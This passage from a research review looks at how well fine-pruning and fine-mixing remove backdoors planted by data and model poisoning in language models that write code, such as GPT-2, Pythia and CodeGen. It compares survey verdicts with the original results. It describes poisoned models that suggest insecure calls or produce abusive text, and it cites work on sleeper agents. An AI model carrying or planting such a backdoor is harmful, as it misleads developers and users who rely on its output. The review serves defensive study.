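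| CodeGen | Yes | No | Not quite, though the loss is uncertain |

Fine-pruning was partly effective, with some drawbacks. It weakened the attack in all three cases, but in none of them did it repair the model completely without drawbacks.

Opinions also differ on how much lost accuracy matters. *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), another literature review, reports that model poisoning reduced accuracy by 1.6% to 2% in the GPT-2 and Pythia experiments, and describes the loss as nearly undetectable for developers. Schuster and colleagues considered a loss of a little over 2 points on GPT-2 too much to accept in exchange for removing the backdoor. Developers who don't notice the first loss are unlikely to notice the second, but a company that compares versions of its model before release could notice both.

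The phrase "unseen attacks" makes sense for a detector built around known triggers, but it is hard to apply to fine-pruning, which uses no information about the trigger, so in that sense every attack is unseen. The phrase would suit an attack built to evade pruning, like the pruning-aware attack of 2018. The GPT-2, Pythia and CodeGen experiments didn't include such an attack, but they show that fine-pruning can leave part of a backdoor in place even when the attacker has made no effort to resist it.

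The survey also wrongly gives 92.7% as the highest success rate of data poisoning on Pythia. Schuster and colleagues report that figure for model poisoning, and their equivalent data-poisoning attack reached 39.5%. Surveys this broad are useful for finding experiments, but their one-line verdicts are a poor substitute for the original results.

The strongest support for the 2025 verdict comes from Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, whose paper neither review cites for its verdict. They found that fine-pruning with 3 GB of clean code almost removed five of six backdoors from CodeGen without reducing its performance. However, Fendley and colleagues themselves cite *Sleeper Agents* as evidence that common defences could not remove a backdoor from models that write code. Those defences relied on further training and did not include pruning, so this evidence doesn't contradict the review's verdict,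 but it is a reason not to extend that verdict to all methods of repairing code models.

### How far the focus on code goes

Both methods were first applied to classifiers, so any focus on code is limited to the generative models in the 2025 review's collection, and it consists of two papers.

Poisoning research as a whole doesn't concentrate on code. Fendley and colleagues note that many of the papers they found use sentiment analysis and other classification tasks. They treat code generation as one of several unusual applications, alongside image generation, answering questions about pictures, and chatbots that an attacker trains to be abusive.

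Researchers who attacked other generative models often tested different defences. One group checked poisoned LoRA matrices for unusual singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Another group protected chatbots by turning toxic language into harmless language. Researchers tried to counter poisoned instructions by putting clean examples into the prompt, training further on clean data, and using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model using people's ratings. All of these reduced the attacks in at least some cases.

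Tests have also become less concentrated on code. *TARE* tested both fine-pruning and fine-mixing on a Qwen chat model in 2026, and the comparisons with DeCNIP applied other kinds of pruning to several chat models.

### Possible reasons for the focus

The sources mention only some of the likely reasons why tests of fine-pruning on generative models focused on code, and none of them presents those reasons as an explanation.

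Fendley and colleagues explain why some other defences don't suit code. Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change that pushes inputs from one class into another, but a model that writes code usually has no fixed set of classes. Fine-pruning needs only the model's weights, its activations and some clean data, so it is easier to apply to such a model. This advantage applies equally to chatbots and translation models, so it explains why researchers would choose fine-pruning for a generative model but not why they would test it on code.

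Researchers may have tried fine-pruning on code partly because other defences performed poorly there. According to *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data*, attackers can get around static analysis, and detectors that examine a model's internal activations wrongly flag many clean files. This explanation is an inference, and it doesn't fit the earliest case. Schuster and colleagues tested two such detectors and fine-pruning in the same paper, so their choice of fine-pruning wasn't a response to earlier findings that the detectors failed on code.

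Both reviews give reasons to study attacks on code models. The survey points to files published online as a route for poisoning, and Fendley and colleagues add that inexperienced or inattentive users may not recognise vulnerable code. It is again an inference that these concerns led researchers to test fine-pruning, because the risk of poisoning shows the need for some defence but not for fine-pruning in particular.

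Tests may also cluster on code because a program can check code for a specific flaw, though this too is an inference. Fendley and colleagues define a success function $F$, which gives each output a value from 0 (the attack failed) to 1 (it succeeded). For a code model, $F$ can be 1 if a suggestion contains the insecure call and 0 if it doesn't, which makes it easy to count the prompts on which the attack succeeded.

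Toxicity is harder to measure this way, because $F$ can take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose four answers from a chatbot score 0.20, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.30. The attack counts as a success with a cut-off of 0.5 but as a failure with a cut-off of 0.6. A repair that lowers all the scores slightly could therefore look like a complete success or like no change, depending on the cut-off. Code avoids this problem, but so does any backdoor with a fixed output. *TARE* checked whether Qwen produced one particular text, so researchers could have run equally clear tests on chat models earlier.

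The availability of HumanEval, a ready-made test that can show how much a repair harms a code model's performance, probably explains little about why the two papers in the review tested code models. Only Aghakhani and colleagues ran it, while Schuster and colleagues used top-five accuracy. Measures also existed for other generative models. Fendley and colleagues mention perplexity and ROUGE, which scores how much a summary overlaps with a reference text.

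The best-supported explanation for the focus on code is that later researchers followed earlier ones. Aghakhani and colleagues reused the 2021 attack by Schuster and colleagues, which they called SIMPLE, and tested fine-pruning as the earlier team had. Rubel and colleagues then repeated the CodeGen procedure. The review's collection has only two papers, so the focus on code could also be partly a coincidence.

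### Fine-mixing and code generators

The 2025 review provides no evidence that fine-mixing works on models that write code. Both papers on code that it covers tested fine-pruning, as did Rubel et al. The main tests of fine-mixing were on text classifiers and one chat model.

The poisoned CodeGen models would suit such a test because their training started from public weights that a defender could partly restore. But the result would be easy to misread because the public CodeGen already suggests some insecure code. Restoring its weights would move the attack rate towards that baseline rather than zero.

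Choosing the reserve ratio would also be harder than on BERT, because the defender needs a stable measure of performance to choose it. If the defender used HumanEval, where a model as small as CodeGen gets noisy scores, that noise could affect how many suspect weights stayed in the model. Perplexity on a large set of held-out code would probably be more stable.
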